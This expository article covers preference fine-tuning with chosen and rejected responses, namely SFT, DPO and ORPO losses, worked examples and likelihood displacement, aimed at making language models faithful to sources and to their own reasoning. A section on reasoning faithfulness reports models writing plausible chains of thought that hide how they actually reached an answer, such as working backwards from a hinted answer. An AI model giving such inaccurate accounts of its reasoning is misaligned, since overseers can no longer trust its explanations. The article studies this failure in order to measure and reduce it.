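# Using rejected responses in preference fine-tuning to make language models more faithful

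## Faithfulness, chosen responses and rejected responses

Large language models sometimes write fluent text that their sources do not support. They also sometimes give reasons for an answer that had little to do with how they produced it. Researchers call both failings unfaithfulness. One family of remedies fine-tunes a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, a better one (the chosen response) and a worse one (the rejected response). The chosen response already shows the model what to write, so it is not obvious what the rejected response contributes.

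### Faithful to a source

*SCOPE* (Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) compares three possible outputs from a model asked to describe a patient in one sentence, based on a single-row hospital record. The record lists a 45-year-old man with a persistent cough and a diagnosis of pneumonia, and gives his treatment only as "antibiotics". The first output says that a 45-year-old man with a cough due to pneumonia receives antibiotics. The second is identical except that it ends with "amoxicillin" instead of "antibiotics". The third describes a 21-year-old woman with a migraine.

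Anyone with the record in hand would catch the migraine error. The amoxicillin error is harder to catch. The record does not name a drug, but doctors often prescribe amoxicillin for pneumonia, so the sentence is plausible as well as fluent, and a nurse who reads it cannot tell that the model added the drug.

Duong and colleagues class this sentence as factual but unfaithful. Factuality is agreement with the world. Context faithfulness is agreement with the supplied text or data, so a faithful output contains only what that text or data supports. The "factual" label is a little generous, because general medical knowledge makes amoxicillin a likely drug for a pneumonia patient but doesn't establish that this patient took it. An output can also be faithful but not factual. If a clerk recorded a 54-year-old man's age as 45, a faithful sentence repeats the mistake, and a model that corrected the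 age without saying so would be more factual but less faithful. In medical transcription, people need the output to match the record, and they can check it against the record without knowing the truth about the patient.

Researchers disagree about how much background knowledge a reader may use when judging whether a source supports a claim. The evaluation prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026) sets a strict standard. The source must directly support, or trivially entail, every factual claim in a sentence. Paraphrase is allowed, and doubtful cases count as unfaithful. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where such a standard is hard to apply. A news story says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963 and collected his sixth in 1986, and a model's summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. The summary is true, but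 only readers who know that the Masters champion receives a green jacket would find that claim in the story.

Ding and colleagues call such sentences "Out-Dependent", meaning that the document alone does not imply them but the document and outside knowledge together do. The amoxicillin sentence is fabricated by their definitions, because no amount of general medical knowledge, added to the record, would reveal the name of this man's drug. The golf sentence is a problem for anyone building training pairs, who has to decide whether it belongs in a chosen or a rejected response. Rejecting such sentences may teach a model to leave out inferences that many readers would welcome.

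### Faithful to the reasoning

Another sense of faithfulness is reasoning faithfulness, which means that a model's stated reasoning or explanation reflects what actually produced its answer.

Much of this reasoning takes the form of a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps that the model writes before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle whose short sides measure 5 and 12 cm. The model writes that a perimeter is the sum of the sides, uses Pythagoras' theorem to calculate the missing side as 13 cm, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm. Users at first had to prompt for such chains. Developers now train models to produce them by default (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*).

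A chain of this sort may not show how the model got to 30, even though it appears to. Barez and colleagues describe a case, documented by Lindsey and other researchers, in which the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote several steps of working that ended at 4. When the researchers traced the computation inside the network, they found that the model had started from the hinted answer and worked backwards to an intermediate value, 0.8, that would lead to it. The written steps looked like trigonometry and did not show that the answer came from the hint.

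A model's reasoning can be unfaithful even when the prompt contains no planted hint and the answer is correct. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59 partly by a rough lookup (something near 36 plus something near 60) and partly by calculation. When asked how it got the result, it described carrying digits from column to column, as children learn to do in school. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites another pattern from ordinary use, in which a model answers "Yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. Something other than the comparisons in its reasoning is probably biasing the model towards "Yes".

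Some explanations come after the answer instead of before it. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, study these with feature attribution, which estimates how much each input word contributed to an output. In one of their examples, a model picks "windy" in a multiple-choice question about sails, and the estimate gives most of the weight to the words "sails" and "windy". They compare two explanations of that choice, one based on wind filling sails and the other on "calm seas", words to which the estimate gave little weight. Both explanations support the same answer, so checking whether the answer is correct cannot show which explanation is more faithful.

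Barez and colleagues require a faithful explanation to identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they combine to produce the answer. It need not list every internal computation. One check they suggest is to replace a step with its negation. If the answer stays the same, the step was irrelevant to it. Checks like this involve changing the model or its input and observing the effect. Reading the explanation carefully is not enough, because an invented chain of reasoning can be perfectly coherent.

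For the same reason, an output can pass one kind of test and fail the other. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a question about Germany's capital. The model receives a document stating that the capital is Berlin, and it answers "Berlin" with a citation (a pointer to the source passage) to that document. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may already have had the answer from its earlier training and attached a document that happened to agree, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. The output is identical in both cases, and it is faithful to the context because the document supports "Berlin", but the citation accurately shows where the answer came from only in the first case.

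A small change to the hospital record example gives the reverse case. Suppose the model writes "amoxicillin" and adds that it assumed the drug because doctors usually prescribe it for pneumonia. If that is why the model wrote the word, the explanation is accurate, but the sentence still goes beyond the record.

The literature uses these words inconsistently. Wallat and colleagues point out that some authors use "answer faithfulness" to mean whether a cited document supports a statement. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "contextual faithfulness" for tests that alter the prompt or the chain of thought and check whether the answer changes, though these are tests of reasoning faithfulness.

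Context faithfulness and reasoning faithfulness both matter in multi-hop questions, whose answers require facts from several places, each leading to the next. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an example: which device, other than the Apple Remote, can control the program that the Apple Remote was originally designed for? One encyclopedia article identifies the program as Front Row, a media player, and a separate article on Front Row gives the answer, the function keys of a keyboard. A model might find both facts in the articles. It might also find the first and guess the second, or recall the answer from memory and write out two steps that appear to lead to it. Context faithfulness depends on whether the articles support each step, and reasoning faithfulness depends on whether the model used those steps to reach its answer.

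### What training on pairs could add

A language model takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the" after the words "So long and thanks for", with the remainder spread over all other tokens. To write, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and computes again.

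The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. This product is tiny for all but very short responses, so researchers usually work with its logarithm, which is the sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities.

The two hospital sentences differ only in their last word, so the difference in their probabilities comes entirely from the probabilities the model assigns to "antibiotics" and "amoxicillin" in that position. The record in the prompt favours "antibiotics", but patterns in medical texts may favour a drug name. Duong and colleagues attribute unfaithful output to this sort of interference between the context and what a model has learned from its training data. The interference can cause errors even when the faithful word is more likely. If "amoxicillin" had a probability of one in ten, about one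 in ten sampled sentences would contain it.

These probabilities come from the model's weights, the billions of numbers that its developers set by pretraining the model to predict the next token in enormous amounts of text. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, adjusting the weights to make some responses more probable and others less. Because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, fine-tuning on hospital records can also improve or worsen what it writes about restaurants or football.

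In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each example consists of a prompt and one good response, with no unfaithful alternative. Training raises the probability of that response token by token. A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, and training shifts the model towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and odds-ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) both do this, using different loss functions (the quantities that training tries to reduce). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) explains that SFT provides a specific response to imitate, while preference training provides a judgement on whole responses, including an indication of what to avoid.

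Preference judgements are relative, so a chosen response can still be wrong. Jurafsky and Martin show a pair from a widely used dataset in which the prompt asks whether ketchup counts as a smoothie. The rejected answer is just "Yes". The chosen answer starts with an admission of ignorance, then claims that Americans call all bottled foods smoothies. Both answers are false, but the chosen one is better. A chosen response in a faithfulness pair can likewise be imperfect, as long as it is more faithful than the rejected one.

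The chosen response already shows the model a faithful answer. To test fairly what the model learns from the unfaithful, rejected response, researchers can train one copy of the model on the chosen responses alone and another on the same chosen responses with rejected ones added, then compare the two.

The rejected response is arguably redundant. Next-token probabilities sum to one, so when SFT raises the probability of "antibiotics", it lowers the total probability of all other tokens. In that sense, SFT already trains against "amoxicillin" without showing the model a response that contains it.

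The problem with this argument is that SFT does not target the reduction at any particular word. Most of the probability could come from words the model was unlikely to write anyway, leaving the likely mistake about as probable as before. The mistake could even become more probable, since "amoxicillin" and "antibiotics" appear in similar contexts and training changes weights that both words share. A rejected response lets training lower the probability of the mistake directly. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, trace the idea to Patrick Winston, whose 1970 work on concept learning stressed the value of near misses, examples that fall just outside a concept. One of their test questions asks which of several substances is a compound. "Table salt" is correct, but that answer alone doesn't show what the concept excludes. Pairing it with "salt water",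 a mixture, as a wrong answer shows where the concept ends.

A model can still learn the wrong lesson from a rejected response that is a near miss. If it is trained to prefer "antibiotics" to "amoxicillin", it might learn not to mention treatments that are missing from the record, as its developers intend. It might equally learn to avoid the word "amoxicillin", or to prefer general terms to specific ones. One pair is consistent with all three lessons, and only a varied collection of pairs can distinguish them. A preference for general terms would be especially easy to mistake for success. The model would write "antibiotics" even when the record named the drug, and a check for unsupported claims would not flag the sentence, although it omitted the name the nurse needed.

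## How SFT, DPO and ORPO use a rejected response

A rejected response affects training only if it appears in the loss, and the SFT loss does not include it. The DPO and ORPO losses both fall as the model makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, but they compare the two differently. ORPO also applies the SFT loss to the chosen response at the same time, whereas DPO normally comes after SFT.

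SFT, DPO and ORPO use the same training loop. A program computes the loss on a small batch of examples, works out the gradient (the direction of weight change that raises the loss fastest) and moves the weights a short step in the opposite direction. The loss formula defines what counts as progress, and its gradient shows how strongly each response affects the weights at a given point in training.

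### SFT: the chosen response alone

For a chosen response of n tokens, the SFT loss is the average negative log-probability of its tokens, or negative log-likelihood:

L_SFT = −(1/n) · [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ]

Here p₁ is the model's probability for the first token, p₂ for the second, and so on. The logarithms are natural. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.693, and it approaches zero as the probabilities approach one. Some papers use the sum instead of the average, which gives long responses more weight.

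In *ORPO*, the paper that introduced odds-ratio preference optimisation, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a model with 350 million parameters, on only the chosen responses from HH-RLHF, a dataset of paired responses in conversations. They tracked the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses during training. Both rose together, and the rejected responses sometimes became more probable than the chosen ones.

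Shared wording explains much of this. The two hospital sentences, for example, are identical up to the name of the drug. If the model gives the shared part a probability of 0.01, and then gives "antibiotics" 0.6 and "amoxicillin" 0.1, the faithful sentence has a probability of 0.006 and the unfaithful one 0.001. SFT on the faithful sentence might raise the shared part to 0.04 and "antibiotics" to 0.8, while lowering "amoxicillin" to 0.05. The faithful sentence then has a probability of 0.032. The probability of the unfaithful sentence has doubled to 0.002, even though the model is half as likely as before to write "amoxicillin" after the shared part.

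Two replies to the same prompt in a chat dataset usually have less text in common than that. They still share a topic, a register and many ordinary words, so a model that learns to write one becomes better at writing the other. Hong and colleagues interpret part of the rise as the model adapting to dialogue in general.

In the hospital example, SFT raised the log-probability of the rejected response but made the error rarer, so such a rise is weaker evidence against SFT than it looks. Readers care how often the model makes the error once it reaches the point where the two sentences diverge. The log-probability of a whole response combines the probability of the error at that point with the probability of everything before it.

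SFT computes its loss only at positions along the chosen response, so it doesn't directly train the model on what follows an error. If a rejected response reads "amoxicillin, three times a day" and the chosen response never mentions amoxicillin, no term in the SFT loss covers the invented dosage that follows it. Any effect SFT has on that dosage is indirect, because the model uses the same weights for both responses.

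### DPO: a gap measured from a reference model

DPO grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers fit a separate reward model to human preferences and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. A penalty of strength β limits how far the language model drifts from the reference model, a frozen copy of its starting point that normally comes from SFT.

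Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. Write π(y) for the probability that the model in training gives to a whole response y, and π_ref(y) for the reference model's probability, both given the same prompt. For any reward r, the model that best trades reward against the penalty satisfies

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities for that prompt sum to one. Rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

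r(y) = β · log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + β · log Z

The next ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of pairwise choices. It sets the probability that a judge prefers the chosen response at σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between zero and one. Z is the same for both responses, so it cancels in the subtraction. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of what remains:

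L_DPO = −log σ( β · { log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] } )

The quantity in curly brackets is the margin, which measures how much more likely the chosen response has become relative to the rejected one since training began. At the first step the two models are identical, so the margin is zero and the loss is 0.693 for every pair, no matter how well the model already distinguishes the two responses.

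A training step on one pair moves the weights in the direction

β · σ(−β · margin) · [∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected)]

where ∇log π(y) is the change in the weights that raises the log-probability of y fastest. The bracket contains two opposing pushes of equal weight, up for the chosen response and down for the rejected one. The σ factor in front starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin grows, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could make the model's output degenerate.

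β sets how far the margin must grow before the pushes fade. The σ factor drops to 0.1 when β times the margin reaches about 2.2. With β = 0.5, that means the chosen response has become 81 times more probable relative to the rejected one than it was under the reference model. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the figure is about 3.5 billion. This is less extreme than it sounds, because π covers the whole response: over a hundred tokens it amounts to a relative gain of about 25 per cent per token.

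For near-identical pairs, the subtraction in the bracket concentrates DPO's update on the words that differ. The hospital sentences share every token before the drug name, so the gradients on those tokens cancel exactly. The remaining gradient raises the probability of "antibiotics" and lowers that of "amoxicillin" in that one position. SFT, by contrast, trains mostly on the shared wording. But DPO's loss depends only on the margin, so it can fall even while the chosen response becomes less probable, an effect called likelihood displacement.

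It is hard to tell from the total loss how much the push towards the chosen response and the push against the rejected one each contribute. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated their effects separately in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*. They trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated responses to general requests, and collected answers from the finished model. They then estimated, at earlier checkpoints, whether each push alone moved the model towards those final answers. On held-out UltraFeedback prompts, nearly all of the movement came from the push towards the chosen response. On helpfulness prompts from HH-RLHF, which the training had not covered, the push against the rejected response at first moved the model away from the final answers and later drove it towards them. A second model, Qwen3-1.7B, showed a similar late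 change. The result hints that rejected responses matter more on unfamiliar prompts, but the study measured movement towards whatever the trained model ended up writing, which need not have been better.

Other methods relax what DPO requires. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues introduced Kahneman–Tversky optimisation in *KTO* (2024). It needs only a label for each response, desirable or undesirable, instead of pairs. Training moves the response's log-ratio to the reference model above a running baseline if the response is desirable and below it if undesirable. With Llama-7B, KTO still outperformed DPO after the researchers discarded up to 90 per cent of the desirable examples. Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), developed for machine translation, keeps the pairs but replaces the reference model with a uniform distribution. *InPars+* (2025) explains that CPO's developers wanted to train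 models to reject the errors that even human reference translations contain, because SFT can only imitate those errors.

### ORPO: an SFT loss plus an odds ratio

ORPO also drops the reference model, and it merges preference training with SFT in a single stage. Its loss is

L_ORPO = L_SFT + λ · L_OR

L_SFT is the loss on the chosen response, as before. L_OR compares the two responses, and λ is the weight on that comparison. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) points out that some software calls this weight "beta". λ has a different function from DPO's β.

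The comparison starts from a length-normalised probability P. To get it, take the average log-probability per token and exponentiate, which gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities. P therefore describes a typical token of the response, and a long response does not score lower merely for being long. It also means that L_SFT is simply −log P(chosen). The odds of a response are

odds = P / (1 − P)

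so a P of 0.5 gives odds of 1 and a P of 0.75 gives odds of 3. The odds ratio, OR, is odds(chosen) divided by odds(rejected), and

L_OR = −log σ(log OR) = log(1 + 1/OR)

The second form is easier to compute by hand. L_OR is 0.693 when the two responses have equal odds, and it falls towards zero as the odds of the chosen response increase relative to those of the rejected one.

Because ORPO has no reference model, its loss depends on the current probabilities of the two responses, not on how much training has changed them. If the untrained model already strongly favors the chosen response, L_OR is low from the first step, whereas DPO's loss starts at 0.693 for every pair. The SFT term also partly replaces the reference model. Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, credit this term with keeping probability on the training responses.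 DPO can shift that probability to text that appears in neither response.

Hong and colleagues use odds instead of a simpler ratio of probabilities because, for the same pair of probabilities, the log odds ratio tends to be larger than the log probability ratio. A loss built on the plain ratio would therefore stay high until the contrast between the chosen and rejected responses was more extreme. In a model still learning the task, that could suppress ordinary words along with the errors. When they tried the plain ratio, the log-probabilities of rejected responses quickly fell below −4 per token. With odds, this happened only after the model had begun to overfit.

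ORPO also takes less compute than DPO because it runs one model on each pair instead of two. Hong and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for one pass through UltraFeedback on two A100 processors. This took 5.5 hours with ORPO and 12.6 hours with DPO, not counting the SFT stage that DPO needs first.

### The ORPO gradient, term by term

The step that reduces L_OR on one pair moves the weights in the direction

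δ · [ ∇log P(chosen) / (1 − P(chosen)) − ∇log P(rejected) / (1 − P(rejected)) ]

with δ = 1 / (1 + OR). Hong and colleagues print this expression as the gradient of the loss, leaving out a minus sign, but their description of its effects matches the version here.

The factor δ has the same function as the σ factor in DPO. If the odds ratio is 9, the model strongly favours the chosen response, so δ is 0.1 and the pair has little further effect. If the odds ratio is one ninth, the model favours the rejected response and δ is 0.9.

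Inside the bracket, one term raises the chosen response and the other lowers the rejected one. Unlike in DPO, the two terms have different weights. Dividing by 1 − P makes the push stronger when the response is already probable. The multiplier is about 1.1 at P = 0.1, 2 at P = 0.5 and 10 at P = 0.9. (A first draft by Hong and colleagues had the stronger push at low probability, and the published version corrects this.) The second term therefore pushes harder against a rejected response that the model is likely to write than against one it would hardly ever produce. This makes plausible errors like "amoxicillin" better training material than absurd ones like the migraine sentence, at least in terms of the size of the push.

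Because the multipliers differ, the upward and downward pushes on shared wording no longer cancel exactly. When the chosen response is more probable than the rejected one, they leave a small upward push on that wording. The SFT term, which gives the whole chosen response a weight of one, adds a much larger upward push.

### A worked example

Suppose that P(chosen) is 0.5 and P(rejected) is 0.4 before training, and that two training runs each raise P(chosen) to 0.6. In case A, P(rejected) also rises, as it did in the SFT experiment on OPT-350M, and reaches 0.5. In case B, it falls to 0.3.

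| | P(chosen) | P(rejected) | Odds ratio | L_SFT | L_OR | Total, λ = 0.1 | Total, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.693 | 0.511 | 0.744 | 1.204 |
| Case A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.511 | 0.511 | 0.562 | 1.022 |
| Case B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 3.5 | 0.511 | 0.251 | 0.536 | 0.762 |

At the start, the odds are 0.5/0.5 = 1 for the chosen response and 0.4/0.6 = 0.667 for the rejected one, so their ratio is 1.5 and L_OR is log(1 + 1/1.5) = 0.511. In case A, the odds become 1.5 and 1. The ratio is still 1.5, so L_OR stays at 0.511. In case B, the odds become 1.5 and 0.429, so the ratio rises to 3.5 and L_OR falls to 0.251.

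The SFT loss drops from 0.693 to 0.511 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish the two runs. The ORPO loss does differ between them, by an amount that depends on λ. With λ = 0.1, the total loss in case B is only 0.026 lower than in case A, which is small next to the 0.182 drop in the SFT term. With λ = 1, the difference is 0.260, which is larger than the SFT drop.

The two values of P in case A add up to 1.1. The probabilities of two different responses to one prompt cannot add up to more than 1, but P is an average over tokens, and Gorbatovski and colleagues note that it is no longer a true probability once normalised. The model may have almost no chance of producing either response word for word.

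DPO would penalize case A slightly more than ORPO does. Suppose each response has ten tokens, the starting model serves as the reference and β is 0.1. The probability of the chosen response has grown by a factor of 1.2 per token and that of the rejected one by 1.25, so the margin is slightly negative and the DPO loss rises from 0.693 to 0.714. In case B the loss falls to 0.486. The two methods differ on case A because the odds ratio treats a move from 0.4 to 0.5 as equal to a move from 0.5 to 0.6, while the plain ratio in DPO treats it as larger.

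At the start, δ is 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.4, so by the gradient formula, L_OR raises the chosen response with a coefficient of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and lowers the rejected one with a coefficient of 0.4 × 1.67 = 0.67. Multiplying L_OR by λ and adding the SFT term gives coefficients of 1.08 for the chosen response and 0.07 for the rejected one when λ = 0.1, and 1.8 and 0.67 when λ = 1. At λ = 0.1, ORPO is close to ordinary SFT, with slight pressure against the rejected response. By the end of case B, δ has fallen to 0.22 and the rejected response's coefficient at λ = 1 has roughly halved, to 0.32.

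### What changing λ can show

When λ = 0, the odds-ratio term disappears and ORPO is SFT on the chosen responses. This makes λ convenient for testing what rejected responses add. If a researcher increases λ from zero while holding the model, prompts and chosen responses fixed, any change in faithfulness must come from the odds-ratio term.

That term also increases the weight on the chosen response. In the worked example, moving λ from 0 to 1 raised the coefficient on the chosen response from 1 to 1.8. Gorbatovski and colleagues show algebraically that L_OR contains the SFT loss, −log P(chosen). A sweep over λ therefore isolates the effect of the whole comparison. To isolate the downward push on the rejected response, one could run the same loss while blocking the gradient through that response, or keep λ fixed and swap in different rejected responses.

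Hong and colleagues trained Mistral on UltraFeedback with λ at 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. With λ = 0.1, the log-probability of the chosen responses rose, that of the rejected responses did not fall, and the two stayed close together, much as in case A. With λ = 0.5, the chosen log-probability rose and the rejected one fell, as in case B. With λ = 1.0, the gap was widest, but both fell. The outcome at a given λ also varies with the model and the data. In their earlier run on OPT-350M, also with λ = 1.0, the rejected log-probability fell while the chosen one rose about as much as under SFT.

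Hong and colleagues then compared λ = 0.1 with λ = 1.0 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions graded by GPT-4. The larger value gave better answers in the humanities, science and role-play categories and worse ones in reasoning, mathematics and extraction. They think the larger λ made the model adapt too closely to the style of the chosen responses. Extraction, which requires finding specified facts in a supplied text, is the category closest to context faithfulness, so the lower score there suggests that a stronger push against bad answers may not help. The evidence is limited, because MT-Bench has only ten questions per category and does not score faithfulness separately.

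Gorbatovski and colleagues instead found that the largest λ did best when they tried 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. They used a different measure, mainly AlpacaEval 2, in which a GPT-4 model compares answers to mostly open-ended requests with a baseline's answers. Their result fits the MT-Bench pattern, where the larger value helped on questions without a fixed answer.

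Neither sweep includes λ = 0, and neither measures faithfulness. The nearest substitute is to compare ORPO with a separate SFT run, and here the results depend on the task:

- On AlpacaEval 2, Gorbatovski and colleagues report a length-adjusted win rate of 6.7 per cent for SFT and 14.8 per cent for ORPO, with both trained on UltraFeedback.
- Ethayarajh and colleagues, using λ = 0.1 on a Mistral-based model, found ORPO slightly ahead of the SFT baseline on a set of hard reasoning tasks (47.5 against 46.3 per cent) and behind it on school mathematics (36.5 against 39.0).
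- With OPT models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, Hong and colleagues found that a reward model preferred ORPO's answers to those of SFT between 69 and 84 per cent of the time.

The OPT result looks the strongest, but the comparison was uneven. Hong and colleagues trained SFT for one pass through the data, but trained ORPO for up to ten and kept the best checkpoint. Some of ORPO's advantage may come from longer training on the chosen responses. In the Llama comparison, the researchers also tuned each method's settings separately. That is a fair way to find the best version of each method, but it means the methods differed in more than their use of the rejected response.

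Gorbatovski and colleagues also tested whether ORPO's loss needs the SFT term. They ran SFT first and then trained on L_OR alone, as DPO does with its own loss. The win rate rose from 14.8 to 24.1 per cent, about level with DPO at 23.4. Keeping the SFT term in the second stage lowered it to 13.4. After careful tuning, they found no consistent advantage for either odds ratios or ratios to a reference model, on instruction following or mathematics. If these findings hold for faithfulness, a study that finds ORPO better than SFT is mostly evidence about using pairs, and much less about the odds ratio. Results from the original one-stage ORPO may also understate how much the same pairs could help.

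### Why ORPO-Distill set λ to 1

*ORPO-Distill* (Singh, Vaddina and Birru, 2025) used ORPO to transfer reasoning from a larger model to smaller ones. The teacher was the 7-billion-parameter InternLM 2.5, and the students were the 1.8-billion-parameter version and TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. For each question, both teacher and student wrote several chains of thought. The teacher's chains that reached the correct answer became chosen responses, and the student's chains that reached a wrong answer became rejected ones.

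They chose λ = 1 because they wanted a strong shift from the rejected chain to the chosen one, to cut off incorrect lines of reasoning. They argue that a smaller value, such as 0.1, suits a slight shift towards a human preference such as helpfulness, where the rejected response is often acceptable but less good. In the worked example, the downward coefficient is 0.67 when λ = 1 and 0.07 when λ = 0.1.

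Singh and colleagues attribute this advice to Hong and colleagues, whose results support it only in part. Hong and colleagues found that a larger λ separated chosen from rejected responses more strongly but hurt reasoning and mathematics. The data may explain why λ = 1 worked for ORPO-Distill. A lower-rated response in UltraFeedback can be correct but terse or badly organised, so penalising it heavily teaches the model little about mathematics. In ORPO-Distill, by contrast, every rejected chain ends in a wrong answer. Even so, a wrong chain can contain many sound steps before the mistake, and L_OR lowers the average log-probability over the whole chain, including those steps. Singh and colleagues report no other value of λ, so their results show that λ = 1 worked but not whether 0.1 or 0.5 would have worked better.

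The baseline was SFT on the same kind of varied teacher chains. Adding a fixed set of rejected student chains raised average accuracy on five question-answering datasets from 37.6 to 41.4 per cent for TinyLlama and from 48.7 to 53.9 per cent for the InternLM student. However, the InternLM student's accuracy fell from 54.5 to 53.2 per cent on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. These figures measure how often the final answer is correct, not whether a student's written steps reflect how it reached that answer, so they are evidence about reasoning accuracy but only suggestive about reasoning faithfulness.

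Singh and colleagues also varied who wrote the rejected chains while keeping the loss the same, which avoids the problem that λ affects both pushes. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the InternLM student scored 40.6 per cent after SFT, 41.7 after ORPO with wrong chains written by the teacher, and 49.3 after ORPO with wrong chains written by the student itself. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, the scores were 42.2, 45.9 and 56.5. Most of the improvement over SFT therefore came from rejecting mistakes that the student itself was inclined to make.

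## When lowering the rejected response also lowers the chosen one

Suppose a model gives a faithful response a log-probability of −10 and an unfaithful one −11. DPO training, with the starting model as the reference and β at 0.1, lowers them to −12 and −20. The chosen response falls by 2 and the rejected one by 9, so the gap between them grows by 7 and the loss drops from 0.693 to −log σ(0.7) = 0.403. But the model is now only about one-seventh as likely to write the faithful response. The loss would be the same if the chosen response had risen to −8 and the rejected one had fallen to −16.

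In real training runs, chosen responses become less likely along with rejected ones often enough to worry people. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports training GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF. From the first pass through the data to the thousandth, the average log-probability of the chosen responses fell from −247.2 to −308.3, and that of the rejected ones fell from −258.9 to −436.9. A thousand passes is far more than normal, but the chosen responses had already dropped to −280.5 by the hundredth. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that chosen responses also became less likely on held-out data after a single pass with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

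In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named likelihood displacement and gave an early systematic analysis of it. They measured it by the average log-probability of the chosen responses across a dataset.

### Where the lost probability goes

When both labelled responses lose probability, responses that nobody labelled must gain it. In the example, the two started with only about 0.006 per cent between them, but Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking DPO* that similar wordings probably lose probability too. They trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and found that the combined probability of the two labelled responses declined steadily under DPO.

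Razin and colleagues used one-word answers to make it easier to see where the probability goes. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the words that gained probability. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the words that gained were variants such as lowercase "yes". They call displacement catastrophic when the probability goes to much worse responses, as in the first example, and benign when it goes to equally good ones.

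With the hospital pair, benign displacement might move probability from "antibiotics" to "antibiotic treatment". Catastrophic displacement might move it to "azithromycin", another drug that the record never mentions. Training would still have made "amoxicillin" less likely, as intended, so anyone who checked only for the labelled error would think the model had become more faithful.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) gives a more general explanation, which it calls the squeezing effect. Training against a response moves probability mostly towards outputs that the model already favours, and the effect is stronger when the rejected response was already improbable. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) presents a similar theorem, which shows that probability can move to outputs that nobody preferred, particularly those that started out likely. In a test on image captions, *Learning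 Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) found that DPO often put more than 80 per cent of the probability on the single most likely next token. A variant that gave less weight to easy rejected responses kept the figure at 50 to 60 per cent.

Squeezing could make a model more or less faithful, because it concentrates probability on the model's most likely word. This removes errors if that word is the one in the record, but if it is a guess based on pretraining, the guess becomes more frequent.

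### Similarity between the two responses

Earlier researchers had linked displacement to the SFT stage, or to training on many examples or many tokens at once. The one-word tests show that none of these is necessary, because displacement appeared with one prompt and one token per response, and also in models that had not gone through SFT.

Razin and colleagues instead trace the drop in the chosen response's probability to similarity between the model's representations of the chosen and rejected responses. Before choosing a token, the model encodes the text so far as a list of numbers called the hidden vector. Each token in the vocabulary also has a vector, and the token's score is the inner product of that vector and the hidden vector. A DPO step on one-word answers moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector.

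An invented example in two dimensions shows how this can go wrong. Let the chosen response "No" be (1, 0), the rejected response "Never" be (1.2, 1) and "Yes" be (−1, 0), where the first number roughly represents disagreement. "No" minus "Never" is (−0.2, −1). A step in that direction lowers the score of "Never" by 1.24 and that of "No" by 0.2, and raises that of "Yes" by 0.2. The gap between "No" and "Never" grows as intended, but subtracting "Never" also removes the disagreement that the two words share. Once "Never" is rare, further steps move probability from "No" to "Yes".

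Longer responses have a hidden vector at every position. Razin and colleagues sum these vectors for each response, take the inner product of the chosen and rejected sums, and subtract the squared norm of the chosen sum. They call the result the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Their theory predicts more displacement at higher scores, but it makes the simplifying assumption that training can adjust each hidden vector directly.

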